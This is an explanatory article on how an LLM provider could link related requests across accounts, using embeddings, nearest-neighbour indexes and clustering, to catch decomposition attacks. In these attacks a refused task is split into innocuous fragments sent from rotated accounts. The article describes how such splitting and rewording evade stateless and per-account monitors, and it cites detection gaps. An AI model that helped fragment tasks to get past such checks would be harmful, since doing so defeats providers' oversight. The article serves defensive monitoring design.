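# Linking related requests across accounts with nearest-neighbor search and clustering

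## Why compare requests from different accounts

Cross-account linking lets the provider of a large language model, meaning the company that runs it, find related requests that come from different accounts. Its main use is against the decomposition attack, in which an attacker takes a task that the model would refuse, splits it into fragments that each look like a harmless request, and combines the answers outside the model. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) gave an early formal statement of the attack. In it, the attacker infers the forbidden knowledge from answers that the model is allowed to give, without ever extracting a forbidden answer.

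*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmless robotics project in which someone asks about battery chemistry, then motor torque, then sensor calibration. None of the questions is a paraphrase of another, but the answers all help build the same robot. If the builder sent each question from a different account, a provider trying to detect the project would have to pick three ordinary technical questions out of all that week's requests, with no shared name or account number to link them. A provider trying to detect a forbidden project would have the same problem.

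### What a single request or a single account leaves out

A stateless filter judges only the current request. Suppose robots were forbidden and someone building one sent the torque question to such a filter. A student with a physics assignment might send exactly the same question. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the student's request a matched control, meaning a benign request for the same capability as a fragment. Because the two texts are identical, even a better classifier would have to either deny the student an answer or give the builder one of the answers they need.

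In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assembled fifty biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse and weaker models tend to get wrong. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them directly, but it answered 48.3% of the smaller questions that an attacking model had split them into. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42.0%. Brown and colleagues also found that the split questions were considerably harder to classify one at a time than jailbreaks, which are prompts written to keep a model from refusing. Each piece looked more ordinary as the attacker cut a task into more pieces.

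A natural remedy, which the same study proposes, is for the provider to keep a buffer of each user's past requests and responses and block the user once there is enough evidence of misuse. This would work on the robot example if all three questions came from one account. But it depends on a stable identifier for each user, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. If the questions came from three accounts, each history would hold only one question, and the monitor would do no better than the stateless filter.

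*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed monitor on two kinds of split cybersecurity task. The monitor caught essentially every attack at modest false alarm rates when all the steps ran in one conversation, but only about 20% when the steps ran in separate conversations, as they would under separate accounts. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so separating the steps may not explain the whole gap. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports a similar result for a different abuse, in which many accounts collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. Monitors that scored each account separately caught essentially none of these distributed campaigns.

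### Turning requests into vectors

To compare requests across accounts, a provider needs a measure of how alike two texts are. The usual one starts from an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model called an encoder assigns to a text, so that similar texts get nearby vectors. Cosine similarity then compares two vectors by the angle between them. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, which stand for unrelated texts. (It can fall to −1 for opposite directions.)

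Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The vectors below are invented, and each has length 1, so dividing by their lengths has no effect.

| Request | Vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Which battery chemistry suits a small robot? | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| B: What kind of battery is best for a little robot? | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.48 |
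| C: How much torque does a motor need to lift an arm? | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 |

For example, the similarity between A and B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. A request's nearest neighbor is the stored request most similar to it. B is the nearest neighbor of both A and C, but it is much less similar to C. A system links two requests, meaning it judges that they belong together, when their similarity is above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, only A and B are linked. At 0.4, B and C are also linked, but A and C are not.

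A cluster is a group of requests that a system treats as belonging together. Many systems compare each new request with a cluster's centroid, the average of its members' vectors. The centroid of A and B is (0.7, 0.7, 0), and its similarity to C is about 0.42. With the threshold at 0.4, C joins the cluster, even though comparing A and C directly would have kept them apart. Clusters can grow this way until they contain requests that have little to do with one another.

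Similarity scores depend on the encoder. Sentence Transformers, a software library for computing embeddings, documents an example with a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns each text into 384 numbers. Two sentences about fine weather score 0.67 against each other, and a sentence about driving to a stadium scores 0.10 and 0.14 against them. The library's *Quickstart* uses a different encoder to compare sentences with a query about which planet is known as the Red Planet. A sentence about iron minerals on Mars scores 0.61, one about the size of Jupiter 0.44, and one about photosynthesis 0.19. A threshold of 0.4 separates the weather sentences from the stadium sentence, but in the planet example the Jupiter sentence also passes, because it is on the same topic even though it doesn't answer the question. So a provider has to set the threshold for its own encoder, using a sample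 of its own traffic.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall and the false positive rate describe the results at any threshold. Recall is the share of its targets that a system finds, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Because fragments are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that blocks fragments of split tasks, suggests a ceiling of around 0.2% for practical use. Suppose a million requests include 100 fragments, and a system finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.2% of the other requests. It produces 80 correct flags and about 2,000 wrong ones, so about 96% of its flags fall on people who did nothing wrong.

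Recall is also hard to interpret without knowing its unit. The TwinGate paper measures recall by task and counts a task as caught if the system blocks at least one of its fragments. If a system answered the battery and torque questions and blocked only the one about calibration, its recall on the robot task would be 1 when counted by task but one third when counted by request. The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues also counts whole campaigns, but it measures false positives by conversation instead of by request. Liao and colleagues test their search by counting how many of the other fragments of the same task appear near the top of the list. These figures can't be converted directly into one another.

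### Three things a link can mean

A system may link two requests because they share the same wording, the same underlying task or the same actor. Requests can easily share one of these without the others, and ordinary embeddings are not equally good at detecting all three.

Requests A and B in the table are easy to link because they have the same meaning and nearly the same wording, and general-purpose encoders learn to put such pairs close together. If an attacker sends lightly edited copies of one request from fifty accounts, a search over embeddings has a good chance of finding them.

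A shared underlying task is harder to detect, since the battery question and the torque question share no topic. They are connected by the robot, which neither question has to mention. A stranger repairing an electric bicycle also asks about battery chemistry, and an ordinary encoder will probably place that question closer than the torque question to the robot's battery question. A search by topic would then link the wrong people and miss the requests that belong together.

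Researchers disagree somewhat about how badly ordinary embeddings do at linking related requests. The TwinGate paper claims that the steps of a distributed attack share "negligible embedding similarity". Liao and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings could link many related fragments, but not reliably. They used the unmodified all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to search a bank of fragments for the ten nearest neighbors of each query fragment, and these included 69% of the other fragments from the same task. The share fell to 53% after a language model reworded each query once.

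The claims may differ partly because they are about different things. In the table, C's similarity to B is only 0.48, but B is still C's nearest neighbor, so a system that ranks neighbors will find B even though a threshold of 0.7 would exclude it. But if a task has five fragments, a search from one of them can find at most four others, so a ranked list of ten contains at least six requests from other tasks, which the system then has to separate out. The alternative is to improve the encoder. Both groups train an intent encoder, which places fragments of the same task close together even when their topics differ.

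Even a perfect intent encoder would not show that two similar requests came from the same actor. Two hobbyists building the same robot can ask nearly the same questions. Khilar gives everyday causes of such similarity: hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send requests built on one template from several accounts. Grouping requests by account is also unreliable. Sun and colleagues, writing on unlinkable identities, warn that even when the provider can use accounts, timing and routing, a group visible to it "may split one actor or merge unrelated users".

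A set of fragments becomes dangerous when someone pools them, which means combining answers from several accounts where the provider can't see it. The same paper proves that nobody can tell from the text of the requests whether this is happening. If the three questions about the robot came from three people who never met, nobody has the plans for a robot, but the provider's logs could look exactly the same as if one person had combined the answers.

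### From encoding to action

Systems that link requests mostly follow the same sequence: encode, search, group, judge, and act. They differ in how they carry out each step, and some skip a step.

The system first encodes the new request by computing its embedding, then searches the stored vectors for its nearest neighbors. An exact search compares the new vector with every stored one. An approximate search is faster but misses some neighbors. It uses an index, a data structure that leads to likely neighbors without comparing the new vector with every stored one. The grouping step then assigns the request to a cluster or opens a new one. In the robot's case, a successful system would by now have put the three questions together, probably with the electric bicycle request among them.

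The judge decides whether the collected requests are harmful when considered together. Liao and colleagues skip the grouping and give the new request and a few of its neighbors to a language model, which infers the task they most likely serve and labels it harmful or benign. TwinGate uses no language model at this step. It blocks the new request if that request is novel and at least one earlier request lies close enough to it in the intent encoder's space. The monitor of Brown and colleagues first scores how suspicious the new request is on its own, then embeds it and matches it to a cluster. It calls a language model to read across accounts only when the request looks suspicious enough or the cluster contains enough evidence.

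These arrangements save compute in a way that is standard in text search. Comparing stored vectors takes little compute. A model that reads texts together is more accurate but slower, so it runs only on the short list that the vector search returns.

Acting on the verdict can mean refusing the request, sending the group to a human reviewer or closing accounts. It matters a good deal whether the action comes before or after the model's answer goes out.

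A system that blocks answers in advance can use only the current request and earlier ones. The first fragment always gets through because there is nothing to link it to. The builder gets the battery answer, and the torque question is the earliest one that a link could stop. If the project needs every part, one refusal may be enough to stop it, provided the builder cannot ask again. The decision must also be quick. Sun and colleagues observe that a check adds no visible delay if it finishes while the model is still processing the request. If the check waits for the generated text, the provider must either hold back the whole answer or start showing an answer that it cannot take back.

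Reviewing requests afterwards avoids these limits. The provider can run minutes of computation on a cluster, have a person examine it, and use later requests to interpret earlier ones, so a question about calibration can clarify the purpose of a question about batteries asked the week before. But by then the model has already answered. The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues describes a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It could then act against the operators, but they had already received the help.

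The timing also changes the effect of a false link. Khilar treats a flagged group as a pointer for review, so a reviewer who opens the robot cluster can notice that one member is repairing a bicycle. An automatic block would refuse that member's request before anyone had reviewed it.

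## What an index over billions of requests costs

In the robot example, a provider could compare every pair of requests by hand, but a large provider receives billions of requests a day. To refuse a fragment before the model answers, it has to search them while the user waits. The cost depends mainly on how many requests arrive and how long the provider keeps their vectors.

### How many requests there are

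The best public counts are for ChatGPT. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which draws on OpenAI's exact totals, reports 2.627 billion messages a day on consumer plans in late June 2025. By August the count had passed 3 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, though this count seems to include business and education plans. The calculations below use 3 billion a day, or about 34,700 a second.

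Traffic has almost certainly grown since. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian report of figures that OpenAI gave to journalists. If each user still sent as many messages as in August 2025, they would send about 5.1 billion a day in total. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives no daily total, but it finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, so this estimate could be low.

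These counts also leave out the API, the interface through which other companies' programs call the models. OpenAI (2025) reported at its developer conference that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. If an average API request used 1,000 tokens, the API would add 8.6 billion requests a day, but at 10,000 tokens it would add fewer than 1 billion. An attacker can send fragments through either channel, so a provider would want to index both.

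### Storing the vectors

If the encoder produces 768 numbers for each request, a common size, and the provider stores each number in 2 bytes, one vector takes 1,536 bytes, more than the text of a typical short question. A 64-byte compressed code, made by a method described below, takes one twenty-fourth of the space.

| | June 2024, consumer plans | August 2025 | Rough estimate for December 2026 |
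|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 451 million | 3 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Requests a second | 5,200 | 34,700 | 59,000 |
| Full vectors, one day | 0.69 TB | 4.6 TB | 7.8 TB |
| Full vectors, 30 days | 21 TB | 138 TB | 235 TB |
| 64-byte codes, one day | 29 GB | 192 GB | 326 GB |
| 64-byte codes, 30 days | 0.87 TB | 5.8 TB | 9.8 TB |
| Exact search of one day's history, operations a second | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ |

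None of the storage figures is large for a company that runs data centers. A handful of servers, each with 30 TB of flash storage, could hold a month of full vectors. Some designs need more. TwinGate (Sun et al.) runs two encoders and keeps a separate in-memory database for each, which roughly doubles both the storage and the encoding work.

### Why exact search grows with the square of traffic

With 768 numbers per vector, each comparison in an exact search takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 1,536 operations. Comparing one new request against a day's history of 3 billion takes 4.6 × 10¹² operations. At 34,700 new requests a second, the total is 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

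In general, if N requests arrive each day and the provider keeps them for T days, the number of operations a second is

(N / 86,400) × (N × T) × 1,536.

N appears twice because each user adds both searches and requests that other users' searches must cover. If traffic doubles, there are twice as many searches and each one takes twice as long. Chatterji and colleagues report that consumer messages rose from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a day in June 2025. That 5.8-fold increase would have made exact search take about 34 times as much computation. Computation grows only in proportion to the retention period, so searching 30 days of requests takes 30 times as much as searching one day.

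Encoding takes far less computation. A neural network uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. An encoder that outputs 768 numbers usually has about 110 million parameters, so it needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations for a 100-token message. Encoding all the traffic takes 7.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 0.5% of the computation needed for exact search over one day's requests.

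OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but suppose the main model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and processes 1,000 tokens per request, counting both the conversation so far and the answer. It then needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per request, or 6.9 × 10¹⁸ a second at 3 billion requests a day. Exact search of one day's history would add about 2% to that, and exact search of 30 days would add about 70%. On these assumptions, search would need as much computation as the model once the history reached 130 billion requests, which is 43 days of traffic.

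Exact search over a short history is more practical than it sounds, even at 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU), has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 2-byte numbers, so around 160 of them at full speed could do the arithmetic for one day's history. To reach that speed, they would have to search for hundreds of requests at once, because an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, and a single search does only one operation per byte. If a provider searched for one request at a time, the processors would be idle most of the time.

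Compute for exact search grows with the square of the number of requests indexed, so indexing a tenth of the traffic takes a hundredth of the compute. Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2% of consumer messages as computer programming. A provider worried only about split programming tasks could index just those requests. If they made up the same share of all its traffic, exact search over one day would need less than a third of one H100 at peak speed. But a filter narrow enough to save much money would probably discard at least one of the robot builder's three questions.

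### Searching without looking at everything

In research on approximate search, recall usually means the share of true nearest neighbors that the index returns. It does not measure whether those neighbors belong to the same task. Locality-sensitive hashing, an older approach, is likely to put similar vectors in the same bucket and searches only the matching buckets. Most large systems now use graphs, inverted lists or both.

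**Graphs in memory.** *Efficient and Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Using Hierarchical Navigable Small World Graphs* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced HNSW, a layered graph in which each stored vector is a point linked to a limited number of nearby points. Every point is on the bottom layer, and a random draw decides how many higher layers it also appears on. With 16 links per point, about one point in 16 reaches the second layer and one in 256 the third, so an index of 3 billion points has around eight layers.

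A search starts at a fixed point on the top layer, which has few points and long-distance links. It moves to the linked point most similar to the new request and repeats this until no linked point is closer. Then it drops to the next layer and continues from the same point. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far, say 200, and follows their links until the list stops improving. A longer list raises recall but takes more time.

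With 200 candidates and up to 32 links each on the bottom layer, the search makes at most about 6,400 comparisons. That takes about 10⁷ operations, compared with 4.6 × 10¹² for the exact search. The number of steps in each search grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of stored points, so doubling the traffic slightly more than doubles the total work.

HNSW saves computation but not memory. Malkov and Yashunin report that its links take about 60 to 450 bytes per point, on top of the vector. For one day of requests, the links add 0.2 to 1.4 TB to the 4.6 TB of vectors. All of this must be in fast memory because the search jumps unpredictably between points. In a test on 200 million image descriptors, which are short vectors summarizing patches of an image, their index needed 64 GB. A compressed index from Faiss, Meta's search library, needed at most about half as much but was slower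 at the same recall.

**Inverted lists with product quantization.** *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search* (Jégou, Douze and Schmid, 2011) instead describes a method that shrinks the vectors and scans fewer of them. The provider first clusters a sample of its vectors to find a set of reference points. Each vector then goes into the inverted list of its closest reference point. A search compares the new vector with the reference points, picks the closest few, and scans only their lists.

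Product quantization compresses what is in the lists. To get a 64-byte code from a vector of 768 numbers, one cuts the vector into 64 pieces of 12 numbers each. For each position, a clustering of sample data supplies 256 typical pieces, and the code records the number of the typical piece that fits best. One byte can store any of 256 numbers, so the whole vector takes 64 bytes. (In practice the code usually describes the difference between the vector and its reference point, which is smaller and easier to approximate.)

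The search estimates distances without unpacking the codes. It first computes the distance from each piece of the new vector to each of the 256 typical pieces for that position and saves the results in a table. The approximate distance to any stored vector is then the sum of 64 table entries.

Suppose one day's 3 billion requests are divided among 262,144 lists of about 11,400 each, and a search scans 64 lists. The search reads about 730,000 codes, or 0.024% of the day's codes, and does about 47 million table lookups. Choosing the lists takes another 4 × 10⁸ operations if the search compares the new vector with every reference point. Even then, the search takes around ten thousand times fewer operations than exact search.

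With this method, the total scanning work still grows with the square of traffic if the number of lists stays the same. When traffic doubles, twice as many requests each scan lists that are twice as long, so the work quadruples. The usual remedy is to increase the number of lists in proportion to the square root of the number of vectors. The work of choosing lists and scanning them then grows with the square root of traffic for each request, and the total work grows with traffic to the power of 1.5.

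Johnson, Douze and Jégou (2017) moved the method to graphics processors in *Billion-scale Similarity Search with GPUs*. On a billion image descriptors compressed to 8 bytes each, one processor took 17.7 microseconds per search, averaged over a large batch. The true nearest neighbor was among the first ten results in only 37.6% of searches, since 8 bytes preserve very little of a vector. In the same study, four consumer processors from 2015 linked a billion vectors to their approximate nearest neighbors in under 12 hours. A provider that reviews its logs afterwards has a similar task.

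**Graphs on disk.** *DiskANN* (Subramanya, Devvrit and colleagues, 2019) combines a graph with compressed codes. It keeps only the codes in memory and stores the full vectors and the graph's links on a solid-state drive, which costs much less per byte than memory but takes around a tenth of a millisecond per read.

Each step of a search now has to read from the drive, so the graph has to lead to the right area in few steps. Before linking point *p* to point *q*, DiskANN checks whether *p* already has a link to a point *r* close to *q*. It drops the link to *q* only if *r* is closer to *q* than *p* is by a set factor, such as 1.2. This keeps more of the long links than dropping the link whenever *r* is closer, so a search can cross the graph in fewer steps.

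To search, the system fetches the record of a starting point, which contains its full vector and its list of links. It uses the compressed codes in memory to estimate which linked points are closest to the new request, fetches several of their records at once, and repeats. At the end, it ranks the candidates by their full vectors, which it has already read. Compression errors can therefore misdirect the search for a while, but they don't affect the final ranking.

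Subramanya and colleagues showed that a billion-point index could run on a workstation with 64 GB of memory. In their test on a billion image descriptors, a 16-core machine answered more than 5,000 searches a second, with an average wait under 3 milliseconds. The index found the true nearest neighbor more than 95% of the time, while compressed indexes using similar memory leveled off at about 50%.

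For the requests considered here, each record would hold a 1,536-byte vector and perhaps 256 bytes of links. Two records fit in the 4,096 bytes that a drive typically reads at once. One day of requests would take about 6.1 TB of drive space and 192 GB of memory for the codes.

### Results at a billion vectors since then

*Results of the NeurIPS'21 Challenge on Billion-Scale Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Simhadri, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition. On a billion image descriptors, the Faiss baseline, restricted to 64 GB of memory, found about 63% of the ten nearest neighbors at 10,000 searches a second. The DiskANN baseline, which could also use a 1 TB drive, found about 95%, but it was only required to run 1,500 searches a second. A provider can therefore recover much of the lost recall with cheap storage if it accepts fewer searches per machine.

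*SPANN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) keeps inverted lists on disk and their reference points in memory. It stores vectors near a boundary in more than one list, so a search is less likely to miss them. SPANN reached 90% recall in about a millisecond with 32 GB of memory, twice as fast as DiskANN at the same recall.

More recent work has mostly improved speed. *FusionANNS* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added one inexpensive graphics processor to a disk-based index and answered 9 to 13 times as many searches per second as SPANN on billion-vector collections. *Achieving Low-Latency Graph-Based Vector Search via Aligning Best-First Search Algorithm with SSD* (Guo and Lu, 2025) changed the order in which a graph search reads from the drive. The search requests new records before the earlier ones have all arrived, which cut latency to roughly a third of DiskANN's.

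Providers can also rent indexes of this size. Amazon announced in December 2025 that a single index in S3 Vectors, its low-cost vector storage service, could hold 2 billion vectors and answer frequent queries in about 100 milliseconds. It gave a limit of about 1,000 single-vector writes a second per index, so a provider with 34,700 new requests a second would need about 35 indexes to keep up.

Most of these tests use image descriptors with about 100 numbers, often stored at one byte per number. A text vector with 768 numbers at 2 bytes per number is twelve times as large as a 128-byte image descriptor, so the speeds will not apply exactly to text vectors.

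High recall in these benchmarks also matters much less to a provider than the size of the collection. If Liao and colleagues had used an index with 95% recall that missed neighbors at random, the share of companion fragments they found would have fallen only from 69% to about 66%. But suppose that in a sample of one million requests, five unrelated ones lie closer to the robot's battery question than the torque question does. Among 3 billion requests from the same population, about 15,000 would, and even a perfect index would leave the torque question off a list of the thousand nearest requests.

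### Keeping the index up to date

The classic benchmarks build an index once and then search it. Subramanya and colleagues took about five days to build their billion-point index on the 64 GB workstation, while ChatGPT receives a billion new messages every eight hours. A provider that keeps vectors for 30 days also has to remove as many as it adds.

Deleting a point from a graph index is awkward because searches may need to pass through it to reach other points. Removing it makes some of its neighbors hard to reach. If the system only marks it as deleted, searches can still use it, but the vector remains in storage after the provider has promised to erase it.

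Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021) proposed a remedy in *FreshDiskANN*, which adds new vectors to a small graph in memory and records deletions in a list. A search covers both this graph and the main one on disk, skipping anything on the deletion list. Periodically, a background process merges the new vectors into the main graph and removes the deleted ones. If a point linked to a deleted point, the process replaces that link with links to the deleted point's neighbors, then trims the point's links using DiskANN's usual rule. The system handled thousands of insertions, deletions and searches a second on one machine, with recall above 95% on the five nearest neighbors.

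Merging reads and writes a lot of data, which can slow searches while it runs. *In-Place Updates of a Graph Index for Streaming Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Xu, Manohar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that repairs the graph at each deletion instead. Each point stores only its outgoing links, so the algorithm searches for the deleted point to find the points that probably link to it. Recall stayed stable over long sequences of updates. *OdinANN* (Guo and Lu, 2026) inserts new vectors directly into the graph on disk to avoid the swings in search time that merging causes.

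Inverted lists are easier to update, since adding a vector means appending it to a list, but drift, a gradual change in what people ask about, affects them more. Their reference points come from a sample of past traffic, so when a new product or a news event produces millions of similar questions, these pile up in a few lists, which become slow to scan. The typical pieces used for compression also fit the new vectors less well, so recall falls even though nothing has broken.

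*SPFresh* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends SPANN so that the index can be updated without periodic rebuilding. When a list of vectors grows too long, the system splits it in two and gives each half a new reference point. It then checks only the vectors near the boundary and moves any that are now closer to a different reference point. In a test on a billion vectors, SPFresh needed 1% of the memory and less than a tenth of the processor cores that a system with periodic rebuilding used at its peak. But only 1% of the vectors in that test changed each day, whereas a 30-day history of requests changes by 3.3% a day and a one-day history changes completely.

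A provider may find it simpler to divide the index by date. Each day's requests go into their own index, which stops changing at midnight and is erased when the retention period ends. An index needs repair only if a user asks for earlier deletion. Each one can also use reference points suited to that day's traffic, but every search has to cover all 30 indexes.

Dividing an index among machines, called sharding, can make the cost grow with the square of traffic again. Suppose each machine holds a billion vectors and every search visits every machine. If traffic doubles, the provider needs twice as many machines to hold the vectors and twice as many copies of each to answer the searches. The cost is still far below that of exact search, but it quadruples. To avoid this, the provider can divide the vectors by similarity instead of by date, so that each search visits only the few machines whose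 reference points are closest. It then has to deal with drift again, and with machines that become overloaded when many people ask about the same thing.

Replacing the encoder causes a more abrupt problem, because vectors from two encoders aren't comparable. If the provider has kept the texts, it could re-encode all 90 billion stored requests, which would take one H100 about 46 days at half its peak speed, or 46 H100s about one day. Otherwise it could run both encoders for a month, until the last of the old vectors expired.

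### The price

The following estimate assumes 3 billion requests a day, arriving at an even rate, with one 768-number vector for each. The rental prices are round assumptions, not quotes, and the totals scale in proportion to them.

- An H100 costs $3 an hour and works at half its peak speed.
- A server with 1 TB of memory costs $8 an hour. Six of them hold one day's HNSW index, and the provider runs two copies to handle the load.
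- A server with 16 cores, 128 GB of memory and 4 TB of flash storage costs $3 an hour. It holds a billion vectors and answers 5,000 searches a second, as DiskANN did with smaller vectors.
- Every search visits the whole history, and the machines run all year.

| Method | Machines, one day of history | Cost a year | Machines, 30 days of history | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search on H100s | 324 | $8.5 million | 9,720 | $255 million |
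| HNSW in memory | 12 | $0.8 million | 360 | $25 million |
| DiskANN on flash | 21 | $0.6 million | 630 | $17 million |

The last row is calculated from the published DiskANN speed. An index of one day's requests needs three shards, with seven copies of each to handle 34,700 searches a second, for a total of 21 machines. An index of thirty days needs 90 shards and 630 machines. Those 630 machines cost $17 million a year, so searching a month of history costs about 1.5 cents per thousand requests.

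The real cost would be higher than the table shows, because traffic has daily peaks and the table leaves out networking, staff and index updates. With 5.1 billion requests a day, the DiskANN estimate would rise to nearly $50 million, because the number of shards and the number of copies would both increase by a factor of 1.7. Better software would lower the cost, as would running searches only for requests that already look somewhat suspicious.

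Using a language model to judge the results would probably cost more than the search. If a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, read ten neighbors of 100 tokens each for every new request, it would need 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, more than three times as many as exact search over a day's history. That would take about 1,100 H100s, which would cost about $30 million a year at the same prices.

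## Grouping a stream as it arrives: story detection on Twitter

An index finds the neighbors of one request. To group a stream of requests, a provider also needs a rule for placing each new one, and it can't revisit billions of earlier decisions every time a request arrives. Researchers worked on a public version of this problem, called first story detection, years before ChatGPT. The system reads a stream of documents and picks out the first one about each new event. It can recognize a first report only by searching for an earlier one and finding none, so it also links all the later reports to earlier ones.

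The story detection task comes from Topic Detection and Tracking (TDT), a series of competitions on news articles. The best systems compared each new article with every earlier one, so they slowed down as the collection grew. *Streaming First Story Detection with Application to Twitter* (Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko, 2010) describes a system that keeps the time and memory for each post constant. The researchers ran it on about 160 million posts.

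### One pass over the posts

The system represents each post as a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more than common ones. It then handles the post in four steps:

1. It computes several short keys from the vector, in such a way that similar vectors often get the same key. Each key leads to a bucket of earlier posts in one of the system's hash tables.
2. From these buckets, it takes a fixed number of posts, choosing those that share the most buckets with the new one, and computes their exact cosine similarity to it. If none is close, it also checks a fixed number of the most recent posts.
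3. If the nearest post is similar enough, the new post joins its thread. Otherwise it starts a new thread.
4. It stores the new post in its buckets. If a bucket is full, the new post overwrites an old one.

Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2012) found in *Using paraphrases for improving first story detection in news and Twitter* that a later version of the system was 3.5 times slower than the 2010 version but 3.5 times faster than the University of Massachusetts's TDT system. This implies that the 2010 version was about 12 times faster than the Massachusetts one. Its accuracy on news was very similar.

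The method's accuracy on Twitter was harder to judge because nobody had a labeled collection of tweets. The 2010 evaluation covered only very high-volume events. These are the easiest to link because each new post has thousands of potential neighbors, while a fragment of a split task has only a few.

### Why similar posts share a bucket

The system computes the keys with locality-sensitive hashing. For each bit of a key, it uses a random vector *u* that it drew at the start. The bit is 1 if the post's vector and *u* lie on the same side of the hyperplane perpendicular to *u*, and 0 if they lie on opposite sides.

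Suppose two posts have vectors at an angle θ. The two vectors lie in a plane, and the hyperplane cuts this plane along a line through the origin. Since *u* is random, the line is equally likely to point in any direction. If one turned it through 180°, it would separate the two vectors for exactly θ of those degrees. The posts therefore get the same bit with probability

p = 1 − θ/180°.

Even unrelated posts, at 90°, agree on half their bits. The system therefore joins *k* bits into a key, which two posts share with probability p^k. This removes most unrelated posts but also many related ones, so the system repeats the process in *L* tables, each with its own random vectors. It misses a related post only if the keys differ in every table, so it finds the post with probability

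1 − (1 − p^k)^L.

The Twitter system used 13 bits and 70 hash tables. The table below also shows results for 32 hash tables, which use less than half the memory.

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Same bit (p) | Same 13-bit key | Found with 32 tables | Found with 70 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.856 | 13.3% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 0.747 | 2.2% | 52% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 66.4° | 0.631 | 0.25% | 8% | 16% |
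| 0.2 | 78.5° | 0.564 | 0.06% | 2% | 4% |

A 13-bit key allows only 8,192 buckets per table. If a provider put a day's 3 billion requests into them, each bucket would hold about 366,000, and a search of 32 tables would return nearly 12 million candidates even if all the stored requests were unrelated. Longer keys would fix this, but they make related requests harder to find. With 31 bits, an average bucket would hold one or two requests, but the provider would need about 6,200 tables to find a neighbor at similarity 0.7 as often as 32 tables do with 13 bits. At 4 bytes per entry, those tables would take up 74 TB, against 4.6 TB for the vectors themselves. The graph and disk indexes described earlier avoid this problem. The Twitter system avoided it by limiting the size of its buckets, which meant discarding most of the tweets it had processed.

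### What rewording costs

The robot example includes the questions "Which battery chemistry suits a small robot?" and "What kind of battery is best for a little robot?" Without grammatical words, each has five words, and they share "battery" and "robot". If all the words have equal weight, the cosine similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. An exact copy of a question would always land in the same buckets as the original, but a system with 70 tables would find one of these two questions when given the other only 16% of the time, and even then it might reject the match as too weak.

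In their 2012 paper, Petrović and colleagues tried to repair such links with tables that pair words with the same meaning. If a table pairs "small" with "little", the system replaces either word with both, each at a weight of about 0.71. The two questions then overlap as if they shared a third word. Their similarity rises to 0.6, and the chance of finding one from the other rises to about 53%. Because the system expands each post before hashing it, the search doesn't change.

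They tested three sources of word pairs on 278,108 news articles, using TDT's standard measure, in which lower is better. It counts first stories that the system overlooks, usually because of a false link, and old stories that it announces as new because it missed a link. On the usual scale, a system that never announced anything would score 1. The Massachusetts system scored 0.706 and the best earlier system 0.661. The new system scored 0.657 with word pairs from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms, and a clearly better 0.575 with pairs extracted automatically from translated texts.

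For Twitter, they collected 50 million tweets from the summer of 2011 and labeled 3,035 of them as belonging to 27 events. The system scored 0.694 without word pairs and 0.679 with pairs from WordNet, where lower is better. Pairs from the other two sources worsened the score to 0.729 and 0.739. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is not very surprising with only 27 events. The collection may also understate the problem, because annotators found tweets by searching for keywords. They added keywords as they went, but a tweet that used none of them would not have been labeled.

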